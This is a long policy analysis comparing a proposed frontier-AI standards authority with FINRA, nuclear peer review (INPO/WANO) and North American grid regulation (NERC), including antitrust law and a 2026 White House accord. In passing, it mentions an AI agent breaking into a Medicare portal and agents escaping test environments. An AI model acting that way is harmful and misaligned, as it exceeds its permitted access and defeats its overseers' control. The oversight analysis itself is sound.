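Dealers on Nasdaq, the market that the NASD then owned, could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that the dealers almost never used the odd eighths for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which benefited the dealers and cost investors money. The SEC investigated and in 1996 found that the NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, and reformed its board.

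Outsiders could discover this because the quotes were public and the SEC had the power to demand records. If the AI authority were lenient with its founders, most of the evidence would be inside the companies, and no regulator would have a right to inspect the authority's files.

FINRA has its own critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of favouring the brokers that fund it, and its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG, a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it did not apply the label to any firm, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG used public records and may have missed facts known to FINRA, but if the power was meant to be used, it is hard to explain why FINRA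 did not use it at all that year.

Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority. FINRA already has more public governors than industry ones, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this may not be enough. Public members' interests can change over time, so a board may keep its official balance but stop reflecting the public's priorities.

They would divide the work instead. Only neutral, non-industry funding would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested". Developers would fund shared testing tools, and independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. Each developer would commit money and model access for several years in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

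That last protection would matter more in AI than in finance. FINRA has thousands of members, and few could seriously damage it by refusing to pay. If three founding companies shared the AI authority's costs equally and one left, the authority would lose a third of its income. It would also lose access to that company's models, which may be worse.

Nguyen and colleagues raise a further problem that FINRA has never faced. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. They recommend deciding in advance which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified. However, secrecy would leave outsiders with less evidence that the authority was treating its founders as strictly as anyone else.

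### The charge that it would shut out rivals

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, his complaint is about who gets a say in writing the rules and "whose interests the rules are protecting". He does not object to rules as such. In November, Cohere signed the Paris Call, whose signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

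The founders have an obvious commercial interest. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many people at these companies sincerely worry about safety, but he told Tom's Hardware that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones.

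Hassabis's plan exempts every model below the frontier and reserves a place on the board for open-source developers. A vote on the board would help a small company more than the exemption, which would protect it only until it reached the frontier. The company would then have to meet standards written by its largest competitors, without the legal and security departments they have.

Some standards would affect downloadable models even if the authority wrote them fairly. Hassabis wants developers to help fix critical weaknesses found after release. OpenAI can change a model on its own servers, but a company that has published its model's weights cannot repair the copies on other people's computers. A strict standard would reflect this real difference in risk, but it would also remove the founders' cheapest competition. A panel with no stake in either kind of model would be more believable in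 concluding that a strict standard was justified than three companies that sell closed models.

### When competition law allows rivals to set safety standards

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and has no general exemption for safety. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most standard-setting by the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits.

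In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire safety association with people who would vote against plastic pipe, which had some safety advantages and threatened their sales. The Supreme Court refused to give the steel pipe makers immunity from competition law. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit buyers, but only if the procedure prevents members with a commercial stake from biasing the result. The Court had already held a standards body liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), after volunteers connected to one manufacturer used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's boiler part was unsafe.

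Competitors also cannot defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that bidding on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition and that any exception should come from Congress.

Under these rulings, the authority would face fairly low legal risk in publishing tests and danger thresholds that any developer could use. The risk would be lower still if it let outsiders take part, based its standards on technical evidence and gave a fair hearing to anyone whose model failed. The companies would also have to avoid discussing prices, customers or launch plans. Warning each other about a new attack should carry little risk, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed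 exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break competition law.

A joint promise not to release any model that fails a test is riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. The companies would need to show that the test measured a serious danger and that no milder measure would be enough. An agreement to slow all development would be the hardest to defend. Amodei and Hassabis both see a case for slowing down, but a court might view such an agreement as a deal between rivals to offer less.

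In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research arrangement to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. Buyers might have had better equipment sooner if the companies had competed to clean up their engines. AI developers that agree on a single safety method could also delay improvements if none of them gains anything by finding a better one.

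The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 offers limited protection from antitrust law. If a standards body notifies the government of its work, it is judged under the rule of reason, and anyone who sues it successfully can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, the body must be open, balance the interests of those affected, decide by consensus and allow appeals. A body whose only members were its three founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, might not meet these conditions. Even if it did, the Act would do little for the three companies, because it protects the organisation but not the companies that take part.

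European law has a similar test. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standards agreement normally does not restrict competition if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. An authority that made its standard compulsory would fall outside that safe harbour and would have to justify the arrangement.

Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption to let developers coordinate on safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking exemptions while they lobbied for new rules. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he warned that this could look like "moat digging", or making it harder for new companies to compete. His suspicion is reasonable, but it is as much a reason to write the exemption carefully as to refuse it. Congress could limit it to the four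 dangers on Amodei's list, require officials to attend the meetings and publish the minutes, and have it expire after two years.

Government oversight would also have helped the three companies argue for immunity from competition law. Courts have sometimes held that securities law displaces competition law where the SEC actively supervises the conduct, as the Supreme Court did for brokers' commissions in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975). By going ahead without an overseer, the companies may avoid a political fight, but they give up their best argument for immunity.

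### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report about the standards authority, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement under which each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

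The accord has two important signatories, Meta and Nvidia, that the planned authority lacks. Both had resisted new AI regulation, and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. They could accept the accord more easily because each company polices itself, with no common test. But two companies could then both honour the accord while their auditors used quite different standards. The authority's plan to certify auditors would address that weakness if the accord's signatories agreed to use certified auditors.

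Amodei, who heads one of the authority's three planned founders, welcomed the accord but added that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei also warned in his November essay against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

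### Could private standards displace public law?

Legislators may decide that an industry body has made a law unnecessary. The White House reportedly used the prospect of industry standards as a reason to wait. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary ones. He and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In 李's account, an unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and officials sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern.

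Kahn replies that an industry body may be a poor model for regulating AI but may also be the most that the present administration will accept. Congress could later write the body's tests into law, much as the Maloney Act built on an existing association. If Congress first spent several years writing a statute, developers would release many more models in the meantime without a common standard.

That argument has weakened since September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027, and their leaders have supported AI legislation, though Trump could still veto it. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and to keep companies liable for the harm they cause even if they have complied. Such a statute could use the authority's methods without treating its judgement as final. Congress could also set a date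 on which testing becomes compulsory, whether or not the companies think their tests are ready, to make it harder for the authority to become a substitute for law.

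## Nuclear operators reviewing each other: INPO and WANO

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), like the planned standards authority for AI, began as an agreement between companies. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979. No statute requires them to belong, but every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member from the start. INPO has always worked alongside a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut down its members' plants.

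### Why one accident threatened every operator

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Almost the same fault had occurred eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a similar reactor. The operators there recovered in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

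President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says the commission recommended a body like INPO, while INPO says only that the commission influenced the industry's decision to create it.

The operators' main motive was fear for the whole industry. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a largely favourable history of INPO, takes its title from their belief that a disaster at one plant would badly hurt them all. Later events supported that belief. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) recounts how Germany completed a withdrawal from nuclear power and hopes for many new American reactors faded after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

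A shared reputation does not by itself make every operator careful. Suppose an operator can save $10 million by delaying maintenance, but the delay raises the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that operator $500 million and each of 21 others $100 million. The operator's own expected loss is $5 million, so it gains by delaying, although the expected loss to the whole industry is $26 million. To change the decision, the other operators have to find out about the delay and make it cost the operator at least another $5 million.

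The Price-Anderson Act already required all reactor owners to contribute if the damage from one accident exceeded the responsible plant's own insurance. Devanney, a blogger who writes on nuclear power, argues that this "suicide pact" produced INPO. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another's accident, much less than it would lose if the government closed its plant.

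### A plant review from start to finish

INPO describes its reviews in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and in an account it wrote in January 2025 for an NRC report. Each plant has a visit about every two years, alternating between a full review, which INPO conducts under the rules of the international body WANO, and a visit by a smaller team.

INPO collects performance data from every plant each month, and its staff may watch work at the plant before the main visit, for example while the reactor is shut for refuelling. A full team has about 18 to 25 people, including INPO staff and engineers and operators from other companies, and usually spends around two weeks on site. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from the industry, typically for 18 to 24 months. In 2025 INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments. The smaller visits start with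 a core team of four and add people if the plant is doing badly.

The team watches maintenance, radiation protection and other routine work, and puts control room crews through simulated emergencies. It compares what it sees with written objectives agreed by INPO and its members, which are often stricter than the law. In 1985, a team visiting the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania found that supervisors spent too little time watching daily work, and recommended that they observe it often and follow up the problems they found.

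At the end of a review, INPO meets the operating company's chief executive and grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The company commits to specific repairs or changes, and the next review team checks them.

Members must keep the reports confidential, on the theory that staff will speak more frankly if outsiders cannot use their words against them. However, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session at an annual conference. Because the public does not see the grades, an executive may be embarrassed in front of the people best able to judge the plant without having to defend it in the press.

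Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, so the operators it insures bear its losses. NEIL also examines INPO's reports for problems that could affect a plant's cover, and its findings influence premiums. In the maintenance example, a premium increase of more than $5 million would make the delay unprofitable.

If a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive can approach the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to obtain. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

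### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described his dealings with the company in a letter to a committee of its board. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC and accepted that management had responded inadequately.

| Date | What INPO did | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
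| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the chief executive | |
| December 1985 | Graded the plant 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticised management and proposed a $200,000 penalty |
| October 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | |
| March 1987 | | Ordered both reactors to shut down |
| September 1987 | Returned the grade to 5 | Rejected the company's account of the problem |
| January 1988 | Wrote to the board committee | |
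| April 1989 | | Allowed the plant to restart |

INPO identified weak supervision and low standards more than two years before the shutdown. It scheduled extra visits, and Pate met the company's leaders privately. They drew up improvement programmes and put the manager of their better plant in charge of both plants, but the operators' behaviour did not change enough.

The decisive information came from six General Electric engineers, one on each shift, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to help raise standards. They saw operators sleeping on duty and told managers. When that failed, they told the NRC. Witnesses later described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Periodic visits are a poor way to detect this kind of misconduct because staff are unlikely to fall asleep when they know a review team is watching.

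The NRC had not prevented it either. Its 1986 penalty, which NRC records link to operators' inattention and complacency, had come nine months before the shutdown. But unlike INPO, the NRC could stop the plant once it had the engineers' evidence. Its order barred a restart until the company produced a detailed plan that satisfied the NRC.

Philadelphia Electric first tried to blame the operators. INPO and a panel of executives from other utilities replied that senior management was at fault. In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted. He could appeal to INPO's role as a safety body but had no legal right to the documents.

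In his letter, Pate called the conduct at the plant an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation". He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held responsible. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, less than a month after Pate wrote, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

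INPO's pressure was most effective after the regulator had closed the plant. By then the company was paying for replacement electricity and needed to persuade the NRC that its management had changed. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including the company's share of a $1.25 million fine. INPO diagnosed the problems with the management, and the NRC's order gave the board a strong reason to accept that diagnosis.

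### WANO and its four centres

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators elsewhere wanted a similar exchange across borders. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London. The centres let operators on both sides of the Cold War work together without putting either side in charge.

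INPO runs the Atlanta centre and represents American operators in WANO. The centre's members also include companies in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China, so the regions are not strictly geographical. INPO and WANO now use the same written objectives, which helps make reviews in different regions comparable.

WANO concentrated on preventing accidents through good operation until 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima and three reactors melted down. Later that year, WANO's members met in Shenzhen and agreed to look more closely at emergency plans, the handling of severe accidents, stored fuel and some features of plant design. They also agreed to full reviews every four years instead of six, and strengthened the London office's role in keeping the four centres consistent.

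The power to close a reactor stayed with national regulators rather than passing to WANO's London office. WANO depends mainly on peer pressure, so it remains close to a coordinating body.

INPO has more authority over its members. They must act on the recommendations in its two most serious categories of warning, and it can require a struggling plant to follow a recovery plan. Members have therefore consented to give it some executive power. But their chief executives dominate its board, approve its dues and could change its powers. INPO cannot withdraw an operator's licence, and each operator remains legally responsible for its own plant.

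Federal regulation relies partly on INPO's system in one area, training. A separate accrediting board judges training programmes, and the NRC accepts its accreditation as a way to meet federal training rules. In 2007, at most two of the board's five members could come from utilities.

### Did peer review make plants safer?

American plants improved greatly after 1979. By INPO's figures, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent, and most plants had none of these shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

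Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is hard to confirm by comparing plants, because every American operator joined at the same time, leaving no similar group outside. INPO's grades are also confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a bad review led to improvement.

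Other things changed in the same years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to protest movements and to stricter regulation after the accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's lobby group NEI, credits operators, INPO, the NRC and the NRC's focus on the largest risks. Operators also gained decades of experience and replaced faulty equipment.

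The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. A hundred reactors running for 45 years provide 4,500 reactor-years of experience. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, there would be a 64 per cent chance of none in that time. At a fifth of that risk, the chance of none would be 91 per cent. The record is good evidence that the risk is not as high as 1 in 1,000, but it is too short to show whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or a fifth of that.

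Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the early warning in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. INPO then sent recommendations to every American plant and checked that each had acted on them.

INPO probably helped, particularly by spreading lessons between plants and identifying poor managers to their peers. The evidence does not show how much it would have achieved without the NRC.

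### Would it work for frontier AI?

Frontier AI has about five leading developers, fewer than INPO's 22 members. They share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia planned new duties for frontier companies in general. But an accident at one developer could also benefit another. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could switch to a rival's model, whereas most American households in 1979 could not choose another electricity company.

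That lack of competition made it easier for utilities to share information, because an operator that explained how to maintain a pump did not lose customers to the operator it had helped. Some American operators now compete in electricity markets and still exchange safety information, so competition does not necessarily end an established system. INPO's members don't share market data, and they may not use the information they exchange for commercial advantage. AI developers would be starting such a system while already competing, and an engineer visiting a rival could learn how it trains its models, which is far more valuable information than a maintenance schedule.

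AI developers also lack a settled measure of safe operation. A reactor produces heat and electricity in much the same way for decades, so shutdowns and radiation doses can be compared between plants and over time. AI models change within months, and incident counts depend partly on how closely each developer monitors for incidents, so a ranking could shame the chief executive of a company that is no less safe than its peers.

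Reviewing how a company works would be more practical than grading its models. INPO mainly examines how people run a plant, not whether they chose the best reactor. A visiting team could check how a developer isolates its test environments and how quickly it tells the victims when an agent escapes. This would complement the developers' tests of each other's models, which cannot reveal much about these practices. The team could include people from several developers under an independent leader, with former employees or government staff examining the most sensitive systems.

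If INPO's staff find something that the law requires an operator to report, they tell the operator first. If the operator does not report it, INPO must make sure that the regulator learns of it. An AI review body could use the same rule to keep most of its conversations with a company private without letting the company hide a serious incident.

Insurance would be harder to copy, because insurers remain reluctant to cover AI. New companies may also feel less bound by a shared history. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in an American government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

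The largest difference is that no AI regulator has power over American developers comparable to the NRC's over nuclear operators. Philadelphia Electric could dispute INPO's findings for years, but it could not restart a reactor without the NRC's permission. The export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic were a poor substitute for that authority. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill also admired INPO, but its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any oil-industry version to supplement strong federal regulation.

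Successful peer review can become a reason to weaken the regulator. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. If the NRC inspects less, it will depend more on operators and INPO to report problems. At Peach Bottom, it took six outside engineers to report them.

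## The North American grid: how a voluntary council became an enforcer

Eleven years before they founded INPO, American utilities joined Canadian ones in a voluntary body to prevent blackouts. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) relied on peer pressure until August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. Congress then authorised binding rules. Since 2007 NERC, now a Corporation instead of a Council, has been able to fine American companies that break them.

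### Why one utility can black out its neighbours

Hundreds of companies own parts of the grid that covers the eastern two-thirds of the United States and much of Canada, but physically it behaves like one machine. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that electricity travels at close to the speed of light and spreads along every available path. A utility therefore can't shut out a neighbour's problem the way a valve shuts off flow in a pipe.

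Suppose three identical lines each carry 600 megawatts into a city and can each carry 1,000 safely. If one fails, the other two can still safely carry 900 each. If a second fails before anyone reacts, the third has to carry 1,800 and fails too, and the power surges onto other companies' lines. The industry's central rule, known as "N minus 1", therefore requires operators to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, NERC's policy gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive another.

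Keeping the margin costs money. A utility has to trim trees, train staff, hold power plants in reserve and occasionally cut off some of its own customers to save the rest of the grid. It pays for this itself, although many of the people it protects may live several states away.

### Thirty-five years of peer pressure

On 9 November 1965 a safety device with too low a setting disconnected a power line in Ontario. Other lines overloaded in turn, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost power. Congress considered a bill in 1967 to create a council on power coordination. According to NERC's chronology, the bill did not pass, but it encouraged the industry to form a council of its own. Utilities in the northeast had already set up a regional council in 1966, and NERC followed in 1968.

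NERC's members were the regional councils, not individual utilities. By 2003 there were ten councils, which jointly paid for NERC and adapted its standards to local conditions. Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 2* explains that the regional council in the northeast wrote the criteria and procedures its members had to meet, while NERC developed standards for the wider system. Below the councils, about 140 control centres balanced supply and demand minute by minute, and 18 "reliability coordinators" watched over larger areas.

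NERC could inspect a utility and report that it had broken a rule, but could not punish it. It depended on what the task force called "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest" of everyone involved. In this period it coordinated utilities fairly well. Most utilities were local monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of precautions through their prices. They also needed each other's help in emergencies.

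### Warnings before 2003

Competition weakened these incentives. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 and later federal orders opened the wholesale electricity market and required utilities to carry competitors' power over their lines. Many companies separated generation from transmission. New firms that owned a few power plants, or only traded electricity, had less reason to spend money on the wider grid, and utilities could no longer be sure of recovering their own spending on it from customers.

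In August 1996 a blackout cut off about 7.5 million customers in the western United States, Canada and Mexico. As in 2003, it began when heavily loaded lines sagged into trees. The western regional council started a compliance programme in 1997, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*, and from 1999 asked its members to sign contracts agreeing to pay penalties for breaking certain rules. The contracts gave the voluntary council some power to punish companies without a new law, but only those that signed.

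A federal task force concluded in 1998 that voluntary compliance was no longer adequate. NERC wanted a law that would make its standards binding. The Senate passed such a bill in 2000, but the House did not. Later versions stalled as part of larger energy bills with more controversial provisions.

The region where the 2003 blackout started had also drawn specific warnings. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was the reliability coordinator for 37 control centres, including that of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, but had less authority over them than its eastern neighbour, PJM, had over its own members. Before approving MISO's arrangements, the federal energy regulator asked NERC whether they were safe. NERC gave a provisional yes and audited both MISO and PJM in late 2002. When the task force reported in 2004, they had still not carried out all of the auditors' recommendations.

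### 14 August 2003

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.14pm | FirstEnergy's alarm system stops working and its operators do not notice |
| 3.05 to 3.41pm | Three major lines in northern Ohio sag into trees and switch off |
| 4.05pm | A fourth major line overloads and switches off, and failures begin to spread |
| 4.10 to 4.12pm | Much of the northeastern grid breaks into separate islands, many without power |

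MISO could not see the danger clearly either, because the software it used to analyse the grid was not working properly for most of the afternoon. Other companies phoned FirstEnergy about trouble on its lines, but without working alarms its operators did not understand how serious the problems were.

The blackout covered parts of eight American states and Ontario, and some American areas had no power for four days. The task force cites estimates that it cost $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States. Québec largely escaped because it exchanges power with its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which act as a buffer. But these links also prevent neighbours from giving instant help when a generator fails.

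The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have stopped the failures from spreading by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much. An operator who made that cut would have left many local people without power to prevent a disaster that nobody would then have seen. The task force recommended protecting operators who make such cuts from lawsuits and retaliation.

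Soon after the blackout, NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said in ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* (2003) that "either somebody broke the rules" or the rules were wrong. Both were true. NERC identified seven violations. FirstEnergy failed to return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes, warn its neighbours, use its analysis software or train its operators adequately. MISO relied on out-of-date data and did not warn other coordinators, and MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for a problem near their boundary. None of the seven concerned the trees, because NERC had no clear rule on how far to trim them.

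The task force's first priority was to make the rules compulsory, with substantial penalties. It judged that clear, binding standards "might have averted" the blackout. That seems about right, because the threat of a fine would have given FirstEnergy's managers a reason to pay for training and backup systems beforehand. The task force also wanted NERC and the regional councils to have funding that made them independent of the companies they oversaw, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

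### How Congress gave the rules force

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided for an "electric reliability organization", a private body that would write and enforce standards under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC gave NERC this role in July 2006, and oversees it much as the SEC oversees FINRA.

Congress could build on NERC, which already had engineers, auditors and regional partners. NERC's old operating policies and planning standards became the basis of the first binding rules. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had submitted, but told NERC to improve 56 of those 83. The approved standards took effect that June.

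| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Writing a standard | A team made up mostly of industry experts, after anyone has proposed the subject |
| Voting on it | Companies and other interested groups |
| Adopting it | NERC's independent board |
| Making it binding in the United States | FERC |
| Auditing companies | Regional entities, which NERC supervises |
| Proposing a penalty | The regional entity, or NERC itself |
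| Reviewing a penalty | NERC, then FERC |
| Hearing a final appeal | A federal court |

For example, if a regional auditor finds that a utility has let trees grow too close to a line, the utility must correct the problem but may contest the finding or negotiate a settlement. NERC reviews any penalty and sends it to FERC. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to examine it or the utility appeals.

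The original maximum penalty was $1 million a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement with FERC and NERC over a blackout the previous year. Most penalties are far smaller, and many minor violations carry no penalty if the company corrects them.

NERC imposes penalties, but it does not run the grid. Utilities and regional operators still decide which power plants to use and when to cut off customers.

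### What stayed divided

FERC cannot write a standard itself, but it can approve NERC's draft, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject. In March 2026, for instance, it approved 11 updated cyber security standards but told NERC to supervise how companies used alternative safeguards, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. FERC can also investigate and penalise companies on its own authority, so it can act even if a regional auditor is lenient.

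Six regional entities now do most of the auditing under agreements with NERC that FERC has approved. They know the local grid and its companies, but some inherited a conflict of interest. The western entity, WECC, was also the region's reliability coordinator, so it helped run the system whose rules it enforced. It held both roles when a blackout hit southern California, Arizona and Mexico in September 2011. WECC moved its coordination work to a separate company in 2014 and agreed to a $16 million settlement over its part in the blackout. In the central states, the Southwest Power Pool ran the grid and housed the entity that audited it, until that entity closed in 2018.

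A body that both runs AI evaluations and certifies evaluators would have a similar conflict, because it would be judging its own work. The reported plans for the AI standards authority leave that possibility open.

FERC's authority stops at the Canadian border. In Canada, provincial authorities decide which standards apply and how to punish violations, though most provinces rely on NERC or a regional entity for some technical work. Ontario made reliability standards compulsory in 2002, before the United States did, but this did not protect it from a failure that began in Ohio. Hydro-Québec followed NERC's standards voluntarily before Québec passed a law in 2006 that let its own energy regulator adopt binding ones. Alberta can modify NERC's standards to suit its market.

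Governments could divide AI evaluation in the same way, sharing test methods but making their own decisions about releases. The Canadian arrangement works partly because Canada and the United States had relied on the same standards for decades, and because neither can disconnect from the other without losing valuable support.

### Is the grid more reliable?

No blackout on the scale of 2003 has spread across the eastern grid since the standards became binding. This is weak evidence that binding standards work, because the region had gone nearly 38 years without a comparable blackout under voluntary rules, and utilities have since bought better sensors and software.

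In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power plants across Texas and neighbouring states. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and over 200 people died. Operators prevented the complete collapse of the Texas grid by cutting off customers in time, which FirstEnergy had not done in 2003. But NERC's binding standards had not made plant owners prepare adequately for the cold.

The grid did better in early 2026, after cold-weather standards had come into force. T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026) reports that a joint review by FERC, NERC and the regional entities found no significant disruption during two severe storms. The loss of generating capacity was similar to that in January 2025, but the review found improvements on earlier winter storms. It credited the new standards, earlier preparation, better coordination and emergency orders from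 the energy secretary. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that the storms had still "brought the system close to the edge". The reviewers write, approve or enforce the standards they were assessing, so a study by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The task force had recommended an independent source of information on reliability in 2004.

NERC's budget exceeds $100 million a year. Electricity users pay nearly all of it through charges that utilities collect, and FERC approves the American part. No single utility can therefore weaken NERC by refusing to pay, whereas a founder of the planned AI authority might weaken the authority that way. Companies spend more than NERC does on the staff, equipment and records they need to comply, but that spending is harder to measure, and smaller utilities have fewer customers to share it among.

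Some of this spending achieved little. In 2013 FERC let NERC retire 34 requirements that mostly created paperwork or repeated other rules. Auditors had also spent time processing minor violations, so in 2011 NERC introduced a simpler procedure for low-risk problems that companies had already corrected.

### Slow rules and industry votes

A standard normally needs a two-thirds majority in an industry ballot before NERC's board can adopt it. NERC groups voters into segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large electricity customers, and averages the percentage of support in each segment. If 60 transmission owners all vote against a standard and ten voters in each of five other segments all vote for it, the standard has the support of only 45 per cent of voters. It still passes with an average of 83 per cent, because five of the six segments voted yes.

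This method stops one large group from outvoting everyone else. But a company that owns both power plants and transmission lines can vote in more than one segment. Most voters also have to obey the standards or have close ties to those who do, so they understand what is practical but benefit when rules are cheap to follow or delayed.

The cold-weather standards show how long the process can take. After cold weather caused outages in Texas and the Southwest in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation. NERC first issued voluntary guidance. FERC approved binding requirements only in August 2021, six months after that year's fatal winter storm, and they took effect in 2023.

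NERC can act much faster when FERC insists. After gunmen damaged an electrical substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. In 2024 companies repeatedly voted down a standard meant to stop solar farms and batteries from disconnecting during disturbances. FERC had set a deadline, and NERC's board used an emergency power for the first time to force a quicker revision and another vote, in which the standard passed. Companies can therefore use the ballot to delay a rule that FERC wants, but they are unlikely to block it for good.

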